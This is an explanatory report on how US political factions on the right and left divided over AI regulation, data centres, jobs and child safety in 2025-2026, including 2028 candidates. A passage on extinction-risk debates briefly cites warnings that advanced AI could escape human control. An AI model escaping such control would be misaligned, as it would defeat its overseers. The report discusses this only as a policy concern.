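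The dispute over "woke AI" has spread to safety testing more clearly among leaders than among voters. Vance opened his Paris speech by saying he was there to discuss "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", and officials used culture-war language against Anthropic, the company best known for emphasising safety. But the administration also restricted Anthropic's models on security grounds, and its final contract clause lets agencies test for bias and safety together. Vendors must also report any change that materially weakens a model's safeguards within seven days, according to Will. Most Republican voters still put safety ahead of innovation.

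The dispute has had little visible effect on opinion about jobs. Democrats and Republicans were equally worried about manufacturing jobs in early 2026, and Vance presented helping workers and removing bias as separate priorities. Colorado's laws cover who gets hired, but not how many jobs AI might eliminate.

Child safety has also stayed mostly outside the dispute. Making companies liable for harm to children appeals to voters of both parties, and Trump's December order called for a national law that would leave state child-safety rules in place. People who agree that a company should be liable when its chatbot encourages suicide may still disagree about a law on what chatbots should tell teenagers about sex or gender, because legislators would have to decide which answers are harmful.

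## Who on the right wants regulation and who opposes it

Most Republican voters want more regulation of AI, but Republican politicians and activists are divided. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes three camps. Sceptics, who are mostly populists and religious conservatives, want limits. Techno-optimists want the country to build and use AI as fast as possible. The third and largest camp includes the great majority of elected Republicans, who favour business and dislike regulation in general but often know little about AI. They usually side with the optimists, who are few but wealthy and hold senior positions in government.

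The middle camp may be closer to the optimists than that description suggests. The magazine gives Senator Ted Cruz of Texas as its example of a politician trying to balance competing interests, but in 2025 he led the Senate effort for a moratorium on state AI laws.

### The White House and the tech right

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety and commissioned the AI Action Plan. David Sacks, then Trump's main adviser on AI, produced the plan with Sriram Krishnan, who had worked at Andreessen Horowitz, according to Fortune (2025).

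In September 2026, Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the AI industry's growth and said the criminal and civil justice system could deal with bad behaviour, according to *Trump says he will appoint a new AI adviser, without providing details* (2026). His administration has also commonly argued that the leading laboratories can police themselves, Gold (2026) wrote in *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*.

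Courts mostly act after harm has occurred. If a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the patient can sue, and the company may fix the product to avoid another lawsuit. Lawsuits work less well for a disaster too large for any company to pay for, which is one reason supporters of regulation want the government to test frontier models before release.

The tech right has money at stake. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which has invested in the weapons maker Anduril and the coding start-up Replit, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence on government. Many on the tech right also sincerely expect AI to cure diseases and make the country much richer, and they think the United States is in a race with China that it could lose by hesitating. They support preemption because they do not want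 50 states to write 50 sets of rules.

Sacks also argues that much of the public's fear is manufactured. Fortune reported that in November 2025 he blamed "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the work on AI safety. He cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China but only 39 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But Stanford University's AI Index, which published the same figures, also reported 40 percent in Canada and 36 percent in the Netherlands. American opinion looks ordinary for a rich Western country, so the comparison with China doesn't show that a publicity campaign changed it.

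### Free-market institutes

Libertarian and free-market institutes reach similar conclusions, but they do so because they distrust regulators in general. Their scholars argue that laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products already apply to AI, that nobody can predict its uses well enough to write good rules in advance, and that start-ups, unlike large companies, can't afford to comply with many state laws. In 2024 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a "learning period" in which Congress would stop states from passing new AI rules. Republicans in Congress tried to enact a similar measure the following year.

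The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has published a similar argument. *American Exceptionalism Will Win AI* attributes the US lead in technology to economic freedom, competitive markets and talented people, and recommends protecting all three.

These institutes are less reliable allies of Trump than the tech right is. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute criticised the government for buying a stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. By June 2026 Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies too, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Libertarians who oppose safety rules would usually oppose such stakes too, but the optimists and the sceptics are each divided over them.

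### The populist right

Steve Bannon, who advised Trump in his first term and hosts the *War Room* podcast, says that wealthy technology interests want to impose "technofeudalism" on ordinary Americans. Populists like him remember the factory closures of the 1980s through the 2000s, when politicians of both parties promised that free trade would make everyone better off, and they expect AI to hurt the same people again. Bannon has been willing to work with the left. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck endorsed a declaration of AI policy priorities that Bernie Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader also backed.

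Josh Hawley has done more than any other Republican in Congress to push for AI regulation. In autumn 2025, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced one bill to ban AI companions for children and another to make developers submit advanced models to a federal risk evaluation. Hawley represents Missouri, where Trump won easily, and has made opposition to AI increasingly central to his political identity.

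Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for Trump's 2025 budget bill in the House, then admitted that she had not known it contained a moratorium on state AI laws and would have voted against it if she had. She has since joined the opposition to data centres, according to The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement*.

Populists have been clearer about what they fear than about what the government should do, especially on jobs. Laws to protect workers from automation would probably have to tax it, make layoffs harder or pay people who lost their jobs, and Republicans have usually opposed all three. Restrictions on children's chatbots conflict less with these positions, which may be why so many of the right's proposals concern children.

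### Religious conservatives, parents and governors

Religious conservatives object to AI partly because of what it may do to families and partly because of what its builders believe. Some in the industry are transhumanists, who hope technology will let people overcome the limits of human nature, and many Christians see this as an attempt to replace God's creation. Pope Leo's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica humanitas*, was popular with them. Brad Littlejohn, an adviser to the socially conservative Alliance for a Better Future, told The American Conservative that AI was like a runaway train whose builders did not know where it was going, and that it was already hurting children, workers and communities.

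The Institute for Family Studies has supplied much of the evidence for this side, including the survey in which Republican voters in the most pro-Trump states turned against candidates who backed preemption. Several parents who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides or self-harm also testified at a Senate hearing that Hawley chaired in September 2025.

Republican governors have another reason to resist the White House, because preemption would take away their power. In June 2025, 17 of them asked Congress to drop the moratorium. That year, Utah Governor Spencer Cox signed a law on mental health chatbots. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an AI Bill of Rights that would have given parents control over children's use of companion chatbots. When Trump was preparing his order against state AI laws, DeSantis said that an executive order could not override a state legislature.

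Some institutions close to Trump have tried to satisfy both sides. The America First Policy Institute's *America First AI Agenda* (2025) calls for balancing innovation with a duty to uphold American values and human dignity. Both supporters and opponents of a law on children's chatbots could cite that language.

### China hawks

China hawks want the government to keep China from catching up, so they favour strict controls on the AI industry's exports. The main dispute is over advanced chips. Chinese companies that buy them can train better models, and China's army may benefit. Sacks and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, argue for selling the chips to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. AEI and the Hudson Institute oppose the sales, although both are otherwise friendly to the AI industry.

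The same hawks often oppose rules at home because they might slow American companies down. Representative Brian Babin of Texas, who chairs the House science committee, made this argument in July 2026 in *Trump sees the China threat* (Babin, 2026). According to its summary, the race with China depends on "smart policy, not government control".

A Republican's vote for export controls is therefore weak evidence of how they would vote on safety tests. Populists and hawks can unite against Nvidia and then split over a bill about chatbots. The hawks have also struggled to persuade Trump, who agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to approved customers in China. In September 2026 an article listed by the America First Policy Institute complained that powerful AI chips were moving into China again.

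### Two conservative audiences

Two events in Washington in 2025 show how far apart the right's activists and investors were. In July, several hundred people attended a discussion of the AI Action Plan with the hosts of the technology podcast *All-In*. One host, the venture capitalist David Friedberg, told them that AI was "not destroying jobs". The crowd stood and cheered for Vice President Vance, who said, "If we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders."

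Six weeks later, speakers at the National Conservatism conference, an annual meeting of nationalist and religious conservatives, attacked the same industry. Hawley said only humans should drive cars and trucks. Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who had predicted a moral backlash against AI, warned of mass unemployment followed by "UBI-based communism", in which the state would support people without work through a universal basic income. Speakers also complained that AI weakened children's ability to think, undermined Christianity and gave power to executives with no loyalty to the country.

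Few of these complaints lead directly to safety rules for frontier models. Someone who objects to sexual chatbots might be satisfied with an age limit, and a nationalist may reject any agreement with China to slow AI down. Some AI safety advocates therefore doubted that these conservatives would be lasting allies. Others thought the motive didn't matter much as long as both groups wanted companies to stop.

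### Humans First and the astroturf accusation

Humans First is the most prominent attempt to organise conservative voters against AI companies, but conservatives disagree about whether it is really conservative. Its critics call it "astroturf", meaning a campaign that wealthy interests have disguised as a grassroots movement.

The group began with Joe Allen, who covered AI for Bannon's podcast. In 2025 he discussed the idea with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that researches and lobbies on AI risk. Zhang and a colleague incorporated the group in January 2026, and the center lent it money, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

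Humans First launched in March as a nonpartisan group with one coalition for the left and another for the right. Sacks called the group "a censorship power play" on X, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

A month after that meeting, the group rebranded as a conservative organisation under Amy Kremer. Kremer was an early leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. She also helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, though she did not take part in the attack. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that combining left and right had been a great idea in theory but that "our lexicon is different". Allen preferred the original plan and left.

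Jordan Schachtel argued at length in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, had built the group to sell regulation to the right. Open Philanthropy, which is rooted in that movement and is now called Coefficient Giving, gave the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Much of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

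Berrien's *Fake MAGA?*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire, added that Humans First used Action Network, an organising platform for progressive causes, and that one of the group's organisers had spent years in the Sunrise Movement, a climate group hostile to Trump. Berrien also accused the group of retreating from its "America First" position by calling itself nonpartisan, but it was nonpartisan first and became conservative later.

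Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given money to the center for several years, that Humans First had separated from the center before she joined, and that she had never taken his money. "I'm not for sale," she told the Washington Examiner. But by the summer Humans First had not repaid its loan from the center, and Kremer would not say how large the loan was.

Critics are right that professional AI safety advocates planned Humans First, lent it money and asked former Tea Party organisers whom to hire. They have not shown that effective altruists control what it does now, and some of their evidence is weak. The Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump advocacy group, counted $5.9 billion in spending by the effective altruism movement over six years, but that total includes nonprofit grants and left-wing causes in general, so it does not measure spending on AI. Some critics also have a stake in the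 outcome. Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to the man who led the storming of the Bastille, helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC. Transformer, whose reporting is more sympathetic to Kremer, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

The anger was real, whoever funded Humans First. In July the group joined a protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where demonstrators wanted to stop a local data centre. Few of those who spoke to a reporter knew much more about Humans First than its name. They included Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties. One Florida director for Humans First is vice chairman of a county Republican party, according to Spitfire News.

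### Do the populists have power or only a voice?

In May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed a letter from Humans First asking the president to require a government review of the most powerful models before release. The next month Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* drew on a Washington Post report to describe the challenge from Trump's own base. The headline exaggerated, though the populists had made some gains.

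Their influence might show up in primaries. A Republican in a safe seat usually has more to fear from a Republican challenger than from a Democrat, so legislators would soon change their minds if primary voters were punishing those who sided with AI companies. According to The American Conservative, most elected Republicans still sided with the optimists after Sacks left the White House, which suggests that few of them feared a primary challenge over AI.

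Greene's case shows the risk of angering Trump. He withdrew his endorsement of her in November 2025 and offered to support a challenger, and she left Congress in January 2026 without facing one. They quarreled mainly over the Jeffrey Epstein files rather than AI, but the case gave other Republican critics a reason to blame the companies rather than the president. Kremer does so, and said, "I know the president can be moved on issues."

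Personnel changes weakened the tech right's control over the White House but did not put the populists in control. Sacks left his post in the spring of 2026 because he had used the 130 days the law allowed him as a temporary employee, according to The Daily Signal. He then became co-chair of the president's science council, whose members include Marc Andreessen, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Krishnan left the White House in June.

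The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* reported that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, coordinated AI policy for eight months and that her departure left a gap. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, as his new adviser. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported that Clayton would lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that deals with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies. That gave family and church groups someone to lobby, but the force's stated purpose was to keep America in the lead.

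Policy moved partly in the populists' direction. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their best models for security reviews, according to Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. The June export controls on Anthropic's models were another step towards oversight. Neither step shows that the populists persuaded anyone, since the companies agreed before the May letter and the controls responded to a particular security flaw. In September Trump still said that existing law was enough. In Axios' *AI scrambles the political map*, a source said that nobody in Humans First had "any access, visibility, or influence" in the White House. The group's spokesman, Chris Barron, replied that the president would eventually understand what his base wanted.

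Populists and their allies have been better at blocking laws than at passing them. Republican governors and senators helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, and when Trump asked Congress for a national law in his December order, he spared state rules on child safety. But DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights passed the Florida Senate in 2026 and then stalled, even though Republicans controlled both chambers. The White House told Utah legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill that would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans, and the bill failed.

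These results depend heavily on Trump, whose views on AI do not seem firmly held. Most Republican legislators have no strong opinion of their own, so a president who wanted regulation could probably persuade many of them to support it.

### Republicans and 2028

*Keep an eye on these six Republican candidates to launch 2028 campaigns* (Datoc, 2026) reports that the midterm defeat upset the expected handover from Trump to Vance. In December, a scandal over Nvidia let Republicans criticise Huang even though Trump had defended him. *Republicans with 2028 Aspirations Splinter Over Nvidia* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that possible candidates were dividing into China hawks, friends of the tech right and populists.

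Vance has tried to belong to more than one of these groups. A former venture capitalist, he thinks heavy regulation would help China. He also argues that large AI companies could use regulation to shut out smaller competitors, and in September he called their requests for oversight a "Trojan horse". This lets him attack the companies without supporting a law that would restrain them. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, a critical commentary in the left-leaning magazine Salon, expects other Republicans to copy him. But Vance took a side on Nvidia. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, wrote that he reportedly helped Huang return as chief executive.

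DeSantis has the clearest record of supporting limits on AI. He has backed protections for children and defended the right of states to regulate, and he can say he opposed Trump's policy while Trump was in office. His term as governor ends in January 2027, so he will have to campaign more on his proposals than on laws Florida enacted.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio's position is less clear. As a senator he pressed for tighter controls on technology exports to China, but he joined an administration that loosened some of them, and he has said much less than Vance or DeSantis about domestic regulation. He also may not run in 2028. Crilly (2026), in *Marco Rubio won't run in 2028*, reported in September that Rubio thought the election was unwinnable, though Stokel-Walker still listed him among the leading possible candidates in December.

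Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas offers his party a different position in his essay *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*. Like Babin, he starts from the race with China, but he treats safety as part of winning it. An army gains little from a model that it cannot control or that a foreign government can steal, and a test before release could reveal either problem. But testing can delay a release, and a six-month delay that looks reasonable if China is a year behind looks reckless if it is three months behind. Republican support for safety rules may therefore rise and fall with estimates of China's progress.

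An agreement with China could reduce that difficulty. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, published in September 2026 as technology executives were calling for a slowdown, makes pausing or pacing frontier AI conditional on the United States also getting serious about securing Chinese restraint. A China hawk could accept a slowdown on those terms, but would need a way to check that Beijing was complying.

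## Who on the left wants regulation and who opposes it

Few Democratic politicians defend AI companies as openly as the tech right does. Most want some regulation, but they disagree about how strict it should be, who should profit from AI and whether the country should keep building data centres. The last question divides trade unions, because some of their members build the data centres that others want to stop.

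### Trade unions

The AFL-CIO, a federation of about 65 unions that represents nearly 15 million workers, wants limits on how employers use AI to hire, monitor and replace people. "No robot bosses. No spying bosses," its president, Liz Shuler, said a week after the midterms, according to Gruenberg's *Labor rolls out agenda for the new Congress* (2026).

Democratic governors do not always support regulation. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline people. In September 2026, unions were pressing him to sign new protections, according to CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* (2026).

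Unions also want more power to negotiate over AI. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* (2026) recommends negotiating for a whole industry at once, which would make it harder for a company to undercut its competitors by automating on terms that are worse for workers.

Construction unions have a different interest because data centres give their members work. Data centres account for only 2.3 percent of US construction spending, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026), but they provide much of the work in some places. In central Ohio they account for at least 40 percent of building trades members' working hours, a union official told Levy for *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (2026). A boilermakers' local in Pennsylvania that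 had recruited no apprentices for four years was assembling a class of more than 200.

These unions have lobbied against a statewide moratorium in Maine, a proposal in Illinois to make data centres supply their own energy, and the repeal of a sales tax exemption in Virginia. Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told Levy that the data centres "would still be getting built" if his union opposed them. Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania, has struggled to win her party's support for data centre rules because her bill competes with a union-backed one that she considers weaker.

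The conflict reached Congress in March 2026, when Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause new data centres until national safeguards were in place (Daly, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

| Union | Main concern | Position on the national moratorium, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers | Construction work | Opposed; urged members to lobby Congress |
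| National Nurses United | Software that replaces nurses' judgement and justifies low staffing | Endorsed |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Monitoring and job losses | President wanted a slowdown; no formal endorsement |
| American Federation of Teachers | Protections and safeguards | Not in favour; deferred to the AFL-CIO |
| American Association of University Professors, a teachers' federation affiliate | Not stated | Endorsed |

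By August, the flight attendants' union supported the bill, according to *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026). The AFL-CIO had looked for a compromise at its June convention. Delegates demanded that companies build data centres with union labour and pay their share of energy and water costs. They also called for employers to disclose when they use AI in hiring. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, said the resolution did not go far enough.

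The building trades support some regulation. In January their umbrella organisation, NABTU (2026), backed a bill by Senator Chris Van Hollen that sets labour standards for data centre construction. An electrician can want a data centre built and still object to software that tracks workers on the site. Unions disagree much more about whether to stop construction than about what employers may do with AI.

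### Writers and performers

Writers and actors have won many of their protections through contracts. The agreement that ended the Writers Guild of America's 148-day strike in 2023 lets writers refuse to use AI and bars studios from treating AI output as source material, which protects writers' credit and pay. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck the same year and won a contract that requires studios to get actors' consent and pay them before using their digital replicas.

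These contracts bind studios but not the AI companies that train models on scripts and recordings, so the unions also need legislation. SAG-AFTRA supports the NO FAKES Act, which would let people sue over unauthorised replicas of their voice or likeness. Its Senate sponsors include Democrats Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Thom Tillis. A singer's right to her own voice appeals to conservatives as a form of property, which may explain why this demand has not divided the parties.

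### Civil rights and privacy groups

Civil rights and privacy groups want people to know when software is used to evaluate them, and to be able to challenge the result and control the data used. They also want rules against algorithmic discrimination, which are harder to get through Congress. In 2024, House negotiators tried to attract conservatives to the American Privacy Rights Act, a bipartisan privacy bill, by removing its civil rights section. Civil rights groups turned against the bill, Republican leaders still objected to it, and the committee cancelled its vote.

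Because Congress has done little, these groups rely on state laws and oppose federal preemption. According to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union, the AFL-CIO and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which focuses on AI safety, opposed a bipartisan draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Unions and Americans for Responsible Innovation also signed a letter, published by the Economic Policy Institute, arguing that federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling".

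### Progressives, moderates and governors

Progressives who oppose concentrated corporate power want to change who owns AI and who profits from it. In June 2026 Sanders announced plans for a bill to give the federal government a 50 percent stake in major AI companies. The government would use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions, and the profits could pay for dividends, Medicare or education. Sanders argued that the public deserves a share because companies built AI from people's books, art and social media posts.

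This plan may conflict with Sanders' other proposals. A government that owned half of every major AI company would earn more as those companies grew, so it would have a financial reason not to slow them down. Sanders answers that public representatives on the boards could put people's interests first, but legislators who had promised voters a dividend might not want them to.

Moderates want the growth that AI could bring, and many worry about losing to China. They often prefer milder versions of progressive ideas. For instance, instead of a moratorium, they favour community benefit agreements, in which a developer promises money or improvements to the area. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote the June draft with a Republican, said it would meet AI's threats "without smothering American innovation".

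Progressives suspect that such caution has more to do with donors. In *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight*, Heer (2025) accused Democratic leaders of following the industry's money. A month later, advocacy groups complained that the leaders of a new House Democratic commission on AI had deep ties to large technology companies, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). But those ties evidently do not determine every decision, since the commission rejected Trahan's draft in June, saying it did not "meet the enormity of the moment".

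Governors of states with many technology companies or data centres have to weigh jobs and tax revenue against their voters' anger, and several have changed course. Shapiro said in 2025 that Pennsylvania was "all in on AI" and announced a $20 billion investment alongside Amazon executives. By August 2026 his administration was attacking "irresponsible" data centres. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois revoked tax breaks for data centres. In New York, Hochul had resisted stronger AI rules. After voters objected to data centres, she joined Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator, to make the state the first with a data centre moratorium, Axios reported.

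### Is talk of extinction industry hype?

Some of the left's strongest critics of AI companies have also distrusted people who warn about existential risk. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes a dispute between AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as discrimination and the mistreatment of workers, and AI safety, which focuses on the risk of losing control of more powerful systems. It cautions that many people fit neither description.

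The dispute became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Ethics researchers objected that the letter drew attention away from harms the industry was already causing and toward speculative dangers.

These critics think AI is very unlikely to become uncontrollable, so they believe the warnings mainly exaggerate what the companies' products can do, which is good advertising. They also argue that money and attention spent on a future catastrophe cannot help people who are being turned down for jobs and loans by software now. Some add that wealthy researchers worry about extinction because it is the one harm from AI that would also affect them.

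Safety advocates reply that their opponents often call the warnings hype without showing that they are false. A company can profit from a true claim, and not all the warnings come from people with something to sell. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Safety advocates also say that nobody has a reliable way to control systems more capable than people, and that fixing biased software would help little if such a system escaped control.

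The critics' doubts about what AI can do have not held up well. Some dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect". In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of the acceleration. Faster progress does not prove that AI will threaten humanity, though, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. People who distrust companies' claims about their own products can fairly object to the redactions.

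By 2026 some prominent figures on the left no longer treated the two concerns as competing. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said that warnings of extinction were "no longer the stuff of science fiction" (VitalLaw, *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'*). Most voters do not seem to accept the hype argument. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 60 percent of respondents thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers.

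The two camps could still disagree about priorities. A law requiring tests of frontier models for catastrophic risks would not help a tenant wrongly rejected by a landlord's software.

### The argument about jobs

The economic case for Democrats to turn against AI is that AI may move income from workers to owners. Suppose a company with $10 million in revenue pays $6 million in wages. If AI lets it do the same work for $5 million in wages, its owners keep another $1 million, and the workers' share of revenue falls from 60 to 50 percent. Workers in general could still benefit if competition forced the company to cut its prices or its savings paid for new jobs elsewhere. Democrats who make this case doubt that either will happen without taxes, stronger unions or new laws.

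Leicht expected Democrats to make this argument and Republicans to defend their alliance with the industry by talking about construction work. He argued that the Republican message could work even with few jobs, since a few new building sites would be enough for pictures and speeches. It would also match the party's claim that tariffs bring back manual work, and some Republican voters might enjoy seeing city professionals lose their jobs. But he warned that few measures against AI would protect workers, and that worry about jobs would not necessarily lead to support for regulation.

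Early evidence on employment partly supported his account of who was exposed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records to track employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. It found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed ones, with no similar decline among older workers. But *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, found no discernible disruption across the labour market as a whole. Both results can be true, because young workers in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. Neither study covers the year before the midterms.

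The construction jobs have been less useful to Republicans than Leicht expected. Many went to union members, and Democratic governors such as Shapiro could claim credit for them too.

### What Democrats advertised in 2026

In September 2025 Democrats were preparing to campaign on how AI could harm workers and widen inequality, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook* (2025), but a year later their advertisements were mostly about other topics.

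Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns for Congress or governor that advertised against large technology companies or promised to hold them to account. The Democrats usually blamed the companies and their data centres for the cost of living, or attacked Republicans for taking the industry's donations and cutting its taxes. Mary Peltola, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Alaska, blamed data centres for rising bills.

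| Measure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns with technology-accountability advertisements, July 1 to October 30 | 125 | 28 |
| Spending on advertisements mentioning data centres, January to August | More than $21 million | More than $22 million |
| Number of those advertisements | 127 | 67 |
| Spending on data centre advertisements, general election | $140 million | $28 million |

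The parties spent about equally on ads up to August, according to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), but Democrats outspent Republicans by five to one in the general election, according to Otterbein and Thompson's *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (2026). Both analyses used data from AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising. They may not cover the same races, but that probably doesn't explain such a large change.

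Tech Oversight, which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, based its count on a search of broadcast captions for phrases such as "data center", "big tech" and "kids online". The listed phrases include neither "artificial intelligence" nor "jobs", so the search could have missed an advertisement about AI and layoffs, and it could have included some that had little to do with AI. The introduction refers to "over 130 Democratic campaigns", but the count itself is 125.

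Leicht correctly predicted that Democrats would attack the industry more and tie Republicans to it, but the evidence does not suggest that they campaigned mainly on jobs. This may be because voters readily notice electricity bills and data centres, while a graduate who cannot find work may not know whether AI is the reason.

His forecast about Republicans was less accurate. Trump and many others in his party argued that data centres would bring jobs, but AdImpact could not identify any commercials that made an overtly positive case for them. In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million on the subject and Republicans spent nothing. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium. Republican leaders defended their coalition, but the party's candidates often kept quiet or joined the critics.

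### The 2028 contenders

In August 2026, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders' call to stop building AI that people cannot control (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). None endorsed it, almost none criticised it, and about half did not respond, including Newsom, Harris and former Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg. The pollster Adam Carlson called the party's caution "a big strategic error" and worried that Vance might support a data centre moratorium first.

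Several contenders became more specific after Coxon's resignation the next month.

- Newsom signed two bills the following day on transparency and independent audits of AI models, and called on the federal government to regulate too. His record is mixed, though. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the AFL-CIO in Massachusetts, said an earlier executive order of his "says the right things" but only promised more research, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).
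- Ocasio-Cortez leads the data centre moratorium bill in the House. Her chief of staff would not comment on Sanders' call to halt the technology itself.
- Buttigieg said on television that "of course" AI threatens humanity, and asked for federal regulation like that of nuclear power or aviation.
- Harris is harder to place. As vice president she gave a speech in London in 2023 arguing that present harms from AI, such as an algorithm wrongly ending someone's health coverage, can feel existential to the people they hurt.
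- Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia chaired a hearing on AI and human rights in 2023. He also appears in Hendrix's *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (2026), a collection of statements from midterm victory speeches, but his views on testing frontier models or pausing construction are less clear than Ocasio-Cortez's.

*Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that all five had talked more about AI in the months before the midterms. It cites an analysis of 21 contenders, whose mentions of technology on X had nearly quadrupled since January. Technology became the second most common topic in their press releases, after jobs and the economy. But the releases focused on data centres and phone bans in schools, so the increase is weak evidence of interest in rules for frontier models.

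Rishi Bharwani of Reset Tech, the pro-regulation group that commissioned the analysis, said Democrats were taking "a meaningful advantage" on an issue that had been open to either party. A YouGov poll in September supports that view, but an AP-NORC poll that month does not. Democrats may have an advantage among likely voters, but it may be too weak to last until 2028.

### Will Democrats splinter?

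Advocacy groups are competing to write the Democratic Party's AI policy while its leaders decide what they want. After the midterms, Tomorrow Together, which spent $6.5 million on candidates who favoured more regulation, began a $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Tech Oversight wants Democrats to give up Silicon Valley fundraisers and warns that returning to light regulation would hurt them in 2028. The House Democratic commission, which moderates help to lead, planned to give its own framework to Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, by the end of the year.

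*Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) predicted that the Democratic Party would split into more than two camps. "It's just various tribes warring in the dark," one party insider said. Progressives want moratoriums and worker protections, and business-friendly Democrats want milder versions of them. Other Democrats would start with popular measures such as disclosure rules and limits on addictive features for children. Another group has taken up the safety movement's requests for independent audits and chip export controls.

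Democrats proposed a variety of bills before the election. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) describe a plan by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs for a federal agency and an emergency switch to shut down models. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed constant oversight of frontier models, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a public jobs programme. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

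The camps on the left overlap. Jacobs worked with Beyer on the safety agency and with Casar, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, on a tax plan to protect workers. Congress could also pass several of their proposals together, such as an audit requirement and a jobs programme. But a ban on superintelligence or a national moratorium would stop work that moderates and construction unions want to continue.

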